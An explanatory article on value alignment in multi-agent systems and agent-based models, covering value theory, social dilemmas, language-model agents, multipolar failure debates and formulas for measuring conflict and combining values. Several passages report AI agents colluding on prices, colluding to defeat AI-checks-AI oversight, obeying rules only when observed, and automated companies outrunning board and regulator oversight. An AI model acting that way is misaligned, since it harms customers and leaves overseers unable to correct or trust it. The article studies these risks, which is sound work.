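# Value alignment among interacting agents: multi-agent and agent-based approaches

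## What value alignment, multi-agent systems and agent-based models are

Value alignment is the degree to which the behaviour of an agent or system accords with stated human values. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase also refers to the problem of building machines whose behaviour accords with such values. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, describe it as the design of systems that provably abide by those values. The values have to be stated because nobody can check behaviour against a value until someone has named it and said what counts as meeting it.

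Much alignment research studies a single machine and the people who use it. Another line of research studies many agents together, both people and programs, because each agent changes the others' situation. It uses formal models, simulated societies and experiments on groups of AI programs, and takes much of its vocabulary from psychology and game theory.

### Agents, principals and systems of agents

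An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals, such as a person, a trading program or a housing association. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more narrowly, as things that act, observe the results and adapt their behaviour accordingly. The wider definition suits this field better because many of its simulations consist of programs that follow one fixed rule and never adapt, which the narrower definition would exclude.

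A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The owner of a house is the principal of the estate agent who sells it, and a company is the principal of the software that does its purchasing. An agent can serve its principal well and still act against human values. For example, a bidding program that wins every auction by deceiving the other bidders serves its owner but acts dishonestly.

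In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment, so what one agent does affects the others. Robots in a warehouse are one example, since a robot that stops in an aisle forces the next one to wait or go round. A road with human drivers and self-driving cars is another. The people who run a multi-agent system often did not build its agents. Montes and Sierra point out that the host of a platform may have no access to the inner workings of other parties' programs, and in that case can influence them only from outside.

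An agent-based model is a simulation in which the researcher gives rules to individual agents, lets them interact and observes how the group behaves. A famous early example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which he worked out with coins and graph paper. Agents of two kinds live on a grid, and each moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Each agent would accept a mixed neighbourhood, even one in which its own kind is the minority, but the agents still end up in separate blocks, although the rule doesn't require this.

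The two terms overlap but differ mainly in purpose. Engineers usually build a multi-agent system to perform a task, such as moving goods around a warehouse, while researchers usually build an agent-based model to explain how some behaviour of a group arises. According to *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025), explaining a pattern in agent-based modelling means constructing a mechanism that reproduces it. A model of pedestrians therefore succeeds if they collide as often as real ones do, even though collisions between warehouse robots would be a failure. Some work has features of both. Montes and Sierra simulate a small society that pays taxes and shares out the proceeds, which looks like an agent-based model, but they do it to find good rules for a system that someone might build.

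### Values

Computer scientists who need an account of values mostly take it from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are abstract, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular action or object. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter in an office, a classroom or a football match.

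People also order their values by importance. Two neighbours may both value security and privacy but disagree over a camera in the stairwell because one puts security first and the other puts privacy first. A value system is the set of values held by an agent or group, together with their order or weights. The order matters when values compete. Schwartz (2022) writes that almost any action bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do.

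Schwartz's theory names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighboring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for instance, because someone pursuing personal success is likely to neglect people who need help. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought his survey lacked and found no further basic value, though he grants that no test could prove the list complete. A later version of the theory, used in *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of values in social media, divides the same circle into 19 values.

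The computing literature often borrows the form of Schwartz's theory more than its list of values. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, keep the idea of abstract values with degrees of importance but let the people concerned name the values themselves. The review *Position* (2024) starts from Schwartz's list but supplements it from the alignment literature, because Schwartz was not considering interactions between people and AI and the list might miss something that matters there. The theory also needs to be used with care because it describes what people find important. Power over others is one of its ten values, and even if a survey found that many people prize power, that would not settle whether a machine should help them get it.

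A machine can't check whether an abstract value is met, so the value has to be turned into a concrete goal for each context. Montes and Sierra use equality as an example. In tax policy it may mean redistributing wealth, and between partners at home it may mean splitting the chores evenly. Osman and d'Inverno found similar differences with uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who always asked for help and never offered it. A program can check this by comparing each member's requests with her offers. In a community that supports older people, most of the older members would only ever ask for help, and nobody thought this unfair. They understood fairness as volunteers sharing the work evenly.

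Somebody therefore has to choose the goal. Montes and Sierra leave that choice to the system's designer, and their agents do not work out for themselves what equality requires. Any measurement of how well a system accords with equality so depends on one person's or one group's interpretation of it.

### Norms, conventions and the problems they address

A norm is a rule of behaviour in a group. Researchers in multi-agent systems distinguish norms imposed by an authority from norms that arise among the agents.

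Prescribed norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions set by a designer or an authority. Some cannot be broken, as when an auction site refuses any bid that arrives after closing time. Others are enforced through detection and penalties, so a seller can break a ban on bidding up their own goods and may get away with it. Many prescribed norms also contain numbers that someone has to set. An income tax, for example, cannot be applied until its rate is fixed at, say, 20 percent. A normative system is a set of prescribed norms, with all their parameters fixed, that governs a multi-agent system.

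A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population until most agents follow it, without an authority introducing it. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the naming game, a 1995 simulation by the computer scientist Luc Steels in which agents meet in pairs and the population arrives at a shared vocabulary without central coordination. An authority can later prescribe a convention, as states have done with which side of the road people drive on.

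Driving is also the standard example of a coordination problem, a situation in which agents want to match their actions but must settle on one of several ways to do so. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone uses the same side. Once a convention exists, it needs little enforcement, because a driver who breaks it while others follow it risks a crash.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if all cooperate. Even if the agents formed a habit of cooperating, each would still have a reason to break it, and the more reliably the others cooperated, the more each could gain by exploiting them. Agreement is enough to solve a coordination problem, but solving a social dilemma also requires changing what the agents gain or what they care about.

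### A dilemma between two faithful agents

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with small round numbers, which a story about two farms can illustrate.

Two farms, North and South, draw on the same groundwater. Each farmer uses a program to control irrigation, and the program's only task is to get the best result for that farmer. A program can cooperate by keeping its pumping to a moderate limit, or defect by pumping without limit. The table shows what the season is worth to each farmer, with North's figure first.

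| | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **North defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If South's program cooperates, North's program earns 6 by cooperating or 9 by defecting. If South's program defects, North's earns 0 by cooperating or 3 by defecting. North's program therefore earns 3 more by defecting, whatever South's program does. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning holds for South. Both programs defect, and each farmer ends the season with 3 instead of the 6 each would have had if both programs had cooperated.

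Each program did the best it could for its principal given what the other did, and neither malfunctioned. Yet both principals would have preferred another outcome that was available. Neither farmer can fix this alone, because if North switches to a program that always cooperates while South's keeps defecting, her payoff for the season falls from 3 to 0.

This is a small example of collective misalignment, a group outcome that conflicts with a standard its members meet when tested alone. Each study sets its own standard. Here, the standard is that principals should not end up with an outcome when they would all have preferred another available one. Either program would meet this standard every time if tested against a neighbour with a fixed rate of pumping, and the failure appears only when both programs can choose their own rates.

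The result depends on the numbers covering everything the farmers care about, including any concern for each other. Whatever the other program does, defecting gains a farmer 3 and takes 6 from the neighbour. A farmer who gave her neighbour's harvest more than half the weight of her own would want her program to cooperate, and two such farmers would end up with 6 each. The example also has a single season and no outside rules. Programs that meet year after year can base this year's pumping on what happened last year, and an authority can tax the gains from defecting, which is the kind of norm that Sierra and colleagues study.

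### Language-model agents

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. On its own it only produces text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language-model agent as such a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code around the model. The harness writes the prompt (the text the model receives), calls the model, turns the answer into an action and puts the consequences into the next prompt. It also keeps the records, because the model itself retains nothing between calls.

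An agent built on a language model can replace the hand-written rules in a simulation, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee every situation and write a rule for it. In Schelling's model, the rule is a threshold that the programmer has to choose. With a language model, the programmer could instead describe a household and its neighbours in a paragraph and ask whether the household moves. According to *The Energy Society* (2026), agents of this kind can interpret observations in natural language, keep a history of events, communicate with one another and choose actions as conditions change.

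The example that made the method widely known is Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a short description of its character and a log of everything it has seen and done. At every step the harness records the agent's surroundings and retrieves memories from the log, favouring those that are recent, important and currently relevant. The model then uses them to decide what the agent does next. From time to time it also draws more general conclusions from the log, which are added as new memories. In one run a user gave an agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Although no rule in the program dealt with parties, the agents passed invitations on to one another and a number of them turned up for it, some of them late.

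Language models make agents more flexible but harder to predict. Readers can inspect the rule in Schelling's model, but nobody can tell from inspecting a language model what it will do in a new situation, and van Duijn and colleagues note that a single word in an agent's description can change its behavior. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about human societies, so a pattern in the simulation may come from that training and have little to do with the agents' interaction. This is one of several doubts about what such simulations can establish.

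Language-model agents also make it harder to separate multi-agent systems from agent-based models. An inhabitant of the simulated town represents a person, as agents in social simulations always have. But a company could use much the same combination of model and harness for a real job, such as buying supplies or answering customers. A simulation filled with those agents then tests the product itself alongside others like it.

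## Why researchers treat alignment as a problem of many agents

Work on aligning a language model mostly concerns what that one model produces. Developers collect people's judgements of its answers and train it to give the answers people prefer. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 200 publications and argues that alignment becomes an organisational problem once several models work together, because the agents then need shared norms and ways to coordinate. Machine ethics, which tries to build machines able to reason morally, has a similar gap. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) criticises the field for often disregarding the other agents around a value-guided agent and the norms that govern them all.

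Researchers give four arguments for studying many agents at once. Each rests on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### What "alignment" refers to

The arguments are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "alignment" for different things. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 computer science papers published up to November 2023 and analysed 85 of them in full. Some authors treat alignment as matching the quantity a machine maximises to what a person wants, one group defines it through preferences among norms, and a few papers never define it. The screening favoured papers that tried to define the term, so its use across the whole field is probably vaguer.

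*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of alignment. Agents have aligned objectives if they are working towards the same task. They are aligned with human values if they respect principles such as protecting life. They are aligned with preferences if each does what its own user wants, including following that user's interpretation of those values.

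In one example, a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a commercial logistics company send AI agents to arrange the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake. The agents negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies.

| Meaning of alignment | What it requires after the earthquake | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task objectives | All agents work to deliver aid effectively | Some also pursue profit, publicity or political leverage |
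| Human values | Agents protect life, act openly, respect international law and distribute aid without bias | A breach could harm people or cause political tension |
| Users' preferences | Each agent follows its own principal's wishes | The charity wants aid to follow need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants low costs |

Agents can coordinate well and still produce a bad outcome. Suppose the agents delivering disaster aid quickly agree to fly all of it to the one airport that is open and cheap to reach. The worst-hit villages may then get nothing.

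Carichon and colleagues want researchers to pursue all three together, which they call holistic alignment. Under their definition, agents should complete the task without compromising the plurality of users' preferences and values, or humanity's well-being. When supplies are short, however, a government that wants its own citizens served first and a charity that wants aid to go to those who need it most can't both get what they want. Carichon and colleagues concede that there may be no ideal solution, and suggest choosing among outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which rules out waste but doesn't determine who should give way.

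### A platform's host cannot rewrite the agents

One way to align an agent is to build values into its reasoning, so that it weighs them whenever it chooses a plan. Montes and Sierra grant that this makes an agent's decisions easy to explain, but the approach requires a lot of hand-written information. It also requires complete access to the agent's design, which a platform's host often lacks. An online marketplace, for example, can't inspect a seller's bidding program to see whether it weighs honesty. In an earlier paper, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), Montes and Sierra made the same point about intentions, which participants in a shared space do not make public.

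These researchers propose putting the values into the platform's norms. Alignment then becomes a property of the norms, and the host judges them by the outcomes they produce among whichever agents join.

Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, apply the same reasoning to a system that coordinates a city's traffic, where human drivers and self-driving cars share the streets. The system has no access to how participants make decisions. But it controls the interface through which they all act, so it can decide who enters, what each can do and what information each receives. It can also add its own agents to enforce the rules. Its designers still have to check it against both the values everyone agreed on for the system and what each group wants, because these may differ. For instance, residents want quiet streets, while car manufacturers want a growing market.

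A host who governs agents only through norms can count on nothing beyond compliance. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes an agent that outwardly satisfies a group's rules from one whose own values are compatible with them. The difference matters wherever enforcement is weak, since an agent that obeys only to avoid a fine has no reason to obey when unobserved. Noriega and Plaza avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that all activity passes through the system's interface. Two sellers' programs that fixed prices over a private channel would bypass that interface.

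This argument applies only in some cases. A company that builds every robot in its own warehouse can inspect and change them all, so it does not need to rely on norms alone.

### Aligned with whom, and on what

People disagree, so "aligned with humanity" is an incomplete description of an AI. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier work for studying either a single agent or humanity as a monolith. It argues that solving AI alignment first requires dealing with the difficulty of aligning people with one another. An AI might also be perfectly aligned with someone other than its owner or developer, such as an adversary.

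Kierans and colleagues add that whether a system is aligned can also depend on the subject. In one example, a large retailer uses an AI system to recommend products. When a customer orders groceries, the system suggests familiar items and saves her time, which suits both her and the retailer. Late at night, it leads the same customer to buy holiday decorations on clearance. She regrets the purchase and returns them, so the retailer has to refund her. The customer and the retailer are therefore nearly aligned on food but badly misaligned on household goods. Because a single verdict on the system would hide this difference, Kierans and colleagues propose a score that depends on the population and the subject.

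The argument is strongest where people want incompatible things. Hardly anyone wants an AI to poison the water supply, so the meaning of "aligned with humanity" is clear enough in that case. Its meaning is less clear for many everyday decisions, and a developer may prefer to avoid the question by aligning each agent with one principal. The principals' disagreements then become disagreements between their agents.

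### Agents aligned one by one

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "alignment" in this narrow sense, calling an AI system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. They argue that capable agents can meet this standard, and even have very similar objectives, and still produce disastrous outcomes together. The two farms that pumped their shared groundwater without limit are a mild example.

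Andrew Critch and David Krueger had made a related argument in their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They sorted problems by how many humans delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to. The examples in this table illustrate the four cases.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human** | A person and her scheduling assistant | A warehouse owner and a fleet of robots |
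| **Several humans** | Residents who share one heating controller | Car owners whose self-driving cars share a road |

According to Hammond and colleagues, the vast majority of AI safety research has studied one AI system, often with a single human in mind. Involving more people raises the question of whose wishes count, as it does for the residents and their heating. When there are several AI systems, their interactions can also cause failures, which Hammond and colleagues divide into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

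Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to match their actions. It is most likely when one principal sends out several agents to do a job together, but separate owners can also have nearly the same goal, as drivers do when they want to avoid a crash. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an older language model. They trained one to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

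The experimenters built the clash into the training, so the result is little evidence of how often real cars would block an ambulance. It does show that an agent can follow a good rule and still be dangerous alongside an agent that follows a different one. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents get better at communicating. Agents with the same goal have no motive to lie, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, provided there is time to communicate.

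They define conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be made better for someone without making anyone else worse off. They imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps the user, but if everyone's assistant did it, diners would find every restaurant full and restaurants would face many cancellations. Restaurants haven't needed a rule against this until now because calling them all is tedious.

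Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want. Carichon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level, at their customers' expense. Collusion also threatens safety methods in which a developer uses one AI to check another's work, because the check is of little use if the two cooperate against the developer.

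Hammond and colleagues warn that making agents more capable could worsen both conflict and collusion. A better pricing agent, for example, may be better at discovering that collusion is profitable. They also name seven conditions that make failures more likely, including private information and the difficulty of making promises others can trust. Their report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of many agents working together, so it can't show whether such systems do more harm than good. Governments have begun to take an interest too. An Australian government department funded *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which follows up an earlier report on analysing these risks.

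### Interaction changes the agents

Carichon and colleagues argue that the agents themselves change, as well as their circumstances. They write that alignment research often assumes a system stays aligned once developers have aligned it, whereas agents in a group learn from one another and adapt.

An agent that keeps learning after release can change because other agents affect which actions earn it a reward. A language-model agent can change even without retraining, because its harness puts other agents' messages into the prompt, so each decision depends partly on what the others have said. If the logistics company's agent argued most confidently after the earthquake, the charity's agent might come to accept a plan based on cost, although it would have proposed one based on need if asked alone.

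Carichon and colleagues take their evidence from research on people. Members of a group rely too much on confident peers and check a leader's claims less carefully. Discussion can push a group towards more extreme views, and people feel less responsible for decisions they share with others. The paper contains no experiments on AI agents, and the comparison between people and AI agents is uncertain. People may conform because they fear being disliked, and Carichon and colleagues doubt that emotional differences between people have a counterpart in AI agents. They also leave open whether the harmful patterns would come mainly from agents' dealings with each other or with their users. Finding out whether language-model agents conform in similar ways requires experiments on groups of them.

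A group of agents would change even if no single agent did. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, study systems of people and technology that operate under shared norms. They say such a system is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align. The equilibrium doesn't last, because members come and go and their values develop, so somebody has to keep revising the norms or influencing the members.

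McKinlay and colleagues reach a similar view from their review. They redefine value alignment as an ongoing process in which humans and autonomous agents express abstract values and put them into practice in different contexts, within the cognitive limits of both, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Under this definition, a test before release is only the first of many. Measuring alignment at one moment is still useful, since researchers can repeat the measurement to see whether the result drifts. The review is less informative about language-model agents in particular, because its search ended in November 2023, when research on groups of them was still new.

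### The case for aligning single agents first

The main objection to treating alignment as a problem of many agents is that researchers should solve single-agent alignment first. If every AI served its own principal well, it could warn her of a ruinous competition and help her negotiate a way out, so many joint failures would need no separate solution.

Critch defended the opposite view in two essays, from November 2020 and March 2021. The later one, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, contains several stories about a "multipolar" world, in which many actors have powerful AI and none is in charge. In the first story, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to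 follow, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water. In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers, with the same outcome.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the competition. He therefore wants both to align the agents and to reduce competitive pressure, and sees the two as complementary.

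Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, asked where in the story an aligned AI goes wrong. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and trade at full speed, but would use the proceeds for what the shareholders wanted. If water ran short, every such AI would have a reason to secure some for the people it serves. An AI running a company could also explain the danger to the board and ask for help. On this reading, the companies fail because their AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary way. The story partly supports this reading, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque parameters that training had tuned for productive business.

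Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first a board might meet its AI regularly to correct it. Rivals that skip such meetings move faster, so the board tells its AI to stop asking for them. The AI complies, perhaps after a warning, and then makes more choices that the board would have liked to avoid. Each board wishes the others would slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Critch added that even a tiny shortfall in alignment matters, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic applies only if the shortfalls compound uncorrected, and Christiano expected aligned AIs to help correct them.

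The two farms illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the irrigation programs can talk, and North's promises to pump moderately. Even if South's program believes the promise, it does better by defecting, so the promise alone doesn't change its choice. But a faithful program could advise its farmer to sign a contract under which anyone who pumps without limit pays a fine. If the fine were certain and larger than the 3 a farmer gains by defecting, cooperation would be the better choice. This requires meters that detect excess pumping and a court that will collect the fine.

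The objection therefore depends on more than good alignment. The principals must have something to gain from a deal, somebody must be able to enforce it, and the AIs must arrange it before competition does lasting damage. Critch has to assume that systems able to run whole industries would remain poor at negotiating a truce, and that companies lose ground by looking after human interests. Christiano thought they would lose very little. Critch agreed about the long run but expected ruthless companies to win early, while competition was fastest.

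Neither side had data, and the later literature doesn't show which is right. Hammond and colleagues think AI systems could find settlements that people miss, monitor agreements and act as mediators. They also point out that the selfish motives behind a conflict give people a reason to use AI to win it. New kinds of binding commitment between AI agents might help, but in 2025 many results on them were still theoretical.

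Part of the dispute was about where one more researcher would do the most good. Critch argued that technology companies already try hard to make their systems do what the companies want, and that bargaining between AI-run companies needed another researcher more. He could be right even if single-agent alignment is the more important problem, because many people may already be working on it.

The objection also applies to some of the four arguments more than others. A marketplace host still has to deal with whatever programs arrive, including badly aligned ones, and the residents who share a heating controller still have to decide whose comfort counts. Agents that change when they interact with other agents are harder to classify. Someone who puts single-agent alignment first could say that an agent that abandons its principal's wishes under pressure from other agents was never well aligned.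 But a developer who accepts that standard can't verify that an agent meets it by testing the agent alone.

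## Measuring conflict and combining values in a mixed population

Aligning a system with many people at once requires measuring how far their goals conflict, then combining their values into something the system can act on. Researchers have proposed formulas for both. Most are simple, but they involve choices that can reverse the result.

### The chance that two agents conflict

Kierans and colleagues measure misalignment as the probability that two different agents drawn at random from a population hold incompatible goals. They adapted the idea from a 2017 model of how much of a population disagrees about a topic. In their version, the agents can be people, programs or a mixture. The score covers one "problem area" at a time, such as grocery shopping.

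The calculation needs each agent's goal in the area and a number for each pair of goals. This number, the conflict function, is the probability that the two goals are incompatible. It runs from 0 for goals that are fully compatible to 1 for goals that exclude each other. An agent never conflicts with another that has the same goal, or with one that has no goal in that area. If all the goals exclude each other, the calculation comes down to counting pairs:

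misalignment = 2 × (sum of n₁ × n₂ over every pair of different goals) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of agents, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents holding each of the two goals being compared. Suppose ten residents share one heating controller. Five want 18 degrees, three want 20 and two want 22. The number of pairs of residents who disagree is 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 31, so the score is 62/90, or about 0.69.

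That is higher than Kierans and colleagues say is possible. They state that with k goals the score stays below (k − 1)/k, which is 0.67 for three goals. But the proof in their appendix gives a higher maximum, n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)), for a population of n agents divided evenly among the goals. This maximum falls towards (k − 1)/k as n grows, so the stated limit holds only approximately, for large populations. Two agents with opposed goals score 1, twice the stated limit of 0.5.

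Agents also care about some areas more than others, so each agent gives each area a weight from 0 to 1. The conflict between two agents in an area is multiplied by the geometric mean of their weights for it (the square root of their product). A dispute therefore adds little to the score if one side hardly cares about it. For example, weights of 1 and 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.1, whereas their ordinary average is about 0.5. The overall score is the plain average of the scores for all the areas.

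### What the score picks up and what it misses

Kierans and colleagues ran five simulations in which the agents don't act or respond to one another, so the runs test the formula but can't predict how a society would behave.

In the first two simulations, agents received goals at random. Misalignment scores were erratic in small populations but stabilized as the population grew. The number of problem areas did not affect the level at which they stabilized, while more goals per area increased misalignment. The third simulation lowered the weight that one group gave to its goal. When an area had two goals, a weight of zero removed all misalignment in that area because only one goal still counted. The fourth changed the sizes of the groups, and misalignment peaked when they were equal. In the fifth, populations with the same average level of conflict got similar scores, however that conflict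 was spread across the areas. Most of these results follow from the algebra, but it is reassuring that the score moves in the expected direction.

The case studies are more informative. The first puts numbers on the example of the retailer's recommender system. Kierans and colleagues chose these conflict values themselves:

| Pair | Food | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
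| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With the weights included, misalignment is 0.09 for food and 0.42 for household goods, and the average is 0.26. The largest conflict is between the customer, who wants to avoid impulse purchases, and the recommender, which maximises the value of the basket. The retailer, which wants to clear stock, also conflicts somewhat with its recommender.

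Kierans and colleagues remark that it is easy to add more agents and recalculate. However, the new score can mislead. Suppose there are 98 identical customers, with the same retailer and recommender. Most random pairs now consist of two customers, who agree with each other, so the household score falls from 0.42 to about 0.02, even though the recommender treats every customer as badly as before. A single program that deals with millions of people will have almost no effect on a score of this kind unless the analyst counts it once for each person.

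The second case study uses a scenario from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian. The problem areas are eight kinds of event that CARLA penalises, from hitting a pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. Both agents want to avoid all eight, but Kierans and colleagues assume that the two may conflict over how to do so. They took the car's weights from CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. In a population of 1,000 cars and pedestrians, misalignment was highest when the two groups were equal in size. It stayed low even when the researchers assumed complete conflict, because pedestrians give very little weight to most of the areas.

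Averaging hides the area that matters most here. With the published weights, complete conflict and equal numbers, the overall score works out at about 0.11, but the score for pedestrian collisions alone is about 0.35. The average is lower because it also includes minor traffic offences. Anyone using the score should look at the separate areas before the average, and should ask who chose which areas to include.

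Kierans and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the score. It measures conflict at one moment, though analysts can repeat the measurement to see a trend. It doesn't account for power or hierarchy, so a conflict between two customers counts the same as one between a customer and the company that controls the shop. It also omits cases where one agent's goal helps another's. Because it measures only disagreement, a population whose members all want something terrible gets 0, the lowest possible score.

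### Values as preferences between states

A conflict score can warn a designer that people disagree, but the heating controller still has to pick a temperature. To combine people's values, a program first needs them in a form it can calculate with. Sierra and colleagues represent the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value is then a graded preference between states. For each agent and each value, a number from −1 to 1 gives how much the agent prefers the second state to the first, with 0 for indifference. Someone who values equality between men and women, for instance, gives a positive number to a change from unequal to equal pay. (The same numbers can measure how well a norm serves a value.)

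Working out a group's overall preference requires combining preferences across values and across people, and Sierra and colleagues point out that the order can matter. Suppose two residents are considering whether to replace their building's caretaker with a camera at the front door. Resident A expects the camera to make the building much safer and slightly less private. Resident B thinks the caretaker deters burglars better than a camera would, but intrudes more on residents' privacy.

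| | Security | Privacy | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resident A** | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Resident B** | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **Mean of A and B** | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

Suppose the program is cautious about values, so it scores a change by its lowest rating on any value, but it averages over people. If it takes each person's lowest rating first, A's is −0.2 and B's is −0.4. Their mean is −0.3, so the program rejects the camera. If it averages over people first, both values score 0.2, so the lowest score is 0.2 and the program approves the camera.

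Both calculations are correct. The first takes each resident's worst value before anything can offset it, while the second lets A's gain in security cancel B's loss before taking the worst value. Using plain averages at both steps avoids the problem, giving 0.2 in either order. But it also lets a large gain on one value make up for any loss on another, which many people would not accept for values such as safety.

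### From the name of a value to something a program can check

Sierra and colleagues do not specify how a program should turn the facts about a state into a number. Osman and d'Inverno partly fill this gap with a value taxonomy, a branching diagram with an abstract value such as fairness at the top, narrower versions of it below, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. Every entry has an importance, for example from −1 for something a person opposes to 1 for something they strongly support. An entry's importance must lie between the lowest and highest importance of the entries directly beneath it, and a simple average guarantees this. People can adapt a taxonomy to a new context by changing these numbers, and can remove a property by setting its importance to zero.

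Choosing the property takes some care. For the single mothers who used uHelp, fairness meant balanced give and take. Osman and d'Inverno first consider comparing a member's requests with the number of times others chose her to help. But a member who kept volunteering and was never chosen could then not ask for anything, so their improved version counts her offers instead. In the published formula, however, the property is mistakenly satisfied when requests exceed offers, which rewards the members the mothers wanted to restrain.

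They measure how well a community's behaviour accords with a taxonomy by multiplying each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging the results. In their example, balanced give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and an even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.475. This is a better result than it would be on a scale that goes up to 1, because a community that satisfied both properties completely would score 0.75. The maximum is below 1 because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance.

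A taxonomy can belong to one person or to a group, and a group's taxonomy may differ from those of its members. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should agree on one. They suggest that the method could depend on the setting. For example, uHelp's users might vote, while a hospital might use an elected board of doctors.

### One consensus from many value systems

Voting on the order of values can fail even with three people. Suppose one resident ranks security first, then privacy, then comfort. A second ranks privacy first, then comfort, then security, and a third ranks comfort first, then security, then privacy. Two of the three prefer security to privacy, two prefer privacy to comfort, and two prefer comfort to security, so whichever value the group puts first, a majority prefers another.

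Economists have proved much more general limits of this kind. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that these limits extend to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, which combines people's judgements without anyone choosing a rule for doing so. The paper cites work showing that such training implicitly follows a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns points for every option ranked below it.

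Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, ask instead for the compromise that lies closest to everybody. Each participant's value system has two parts. One records how strongly each action promotes or demotes each value, and the other records how the participant ranks the values against each other. The method combines the two parts separately. In each, it looks for the consensus x that minimises the total distance from the participants' own figures:

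distance = (sum of wᵢ × |xᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is participant i's figure and wᵢ is that participant's weight. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. The number p determines how much large disagreements count, and Lera-Leri and colleagues treat it as an ethical principle, from utilitarian at p = 1 to egalitarian at p = ∞. The effect is easiest to see with five people of equal weight whose figures are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1:

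| p | Consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The median | 0.1 |
| 2 | The mean | 0.26 |
| ∞ | Halfway between the two extremes | 0.5 |

The person at 1 has almost no influence at p = 1, but as much as the other four together at p = ∞, because the method then minimises the largest single disagreement.

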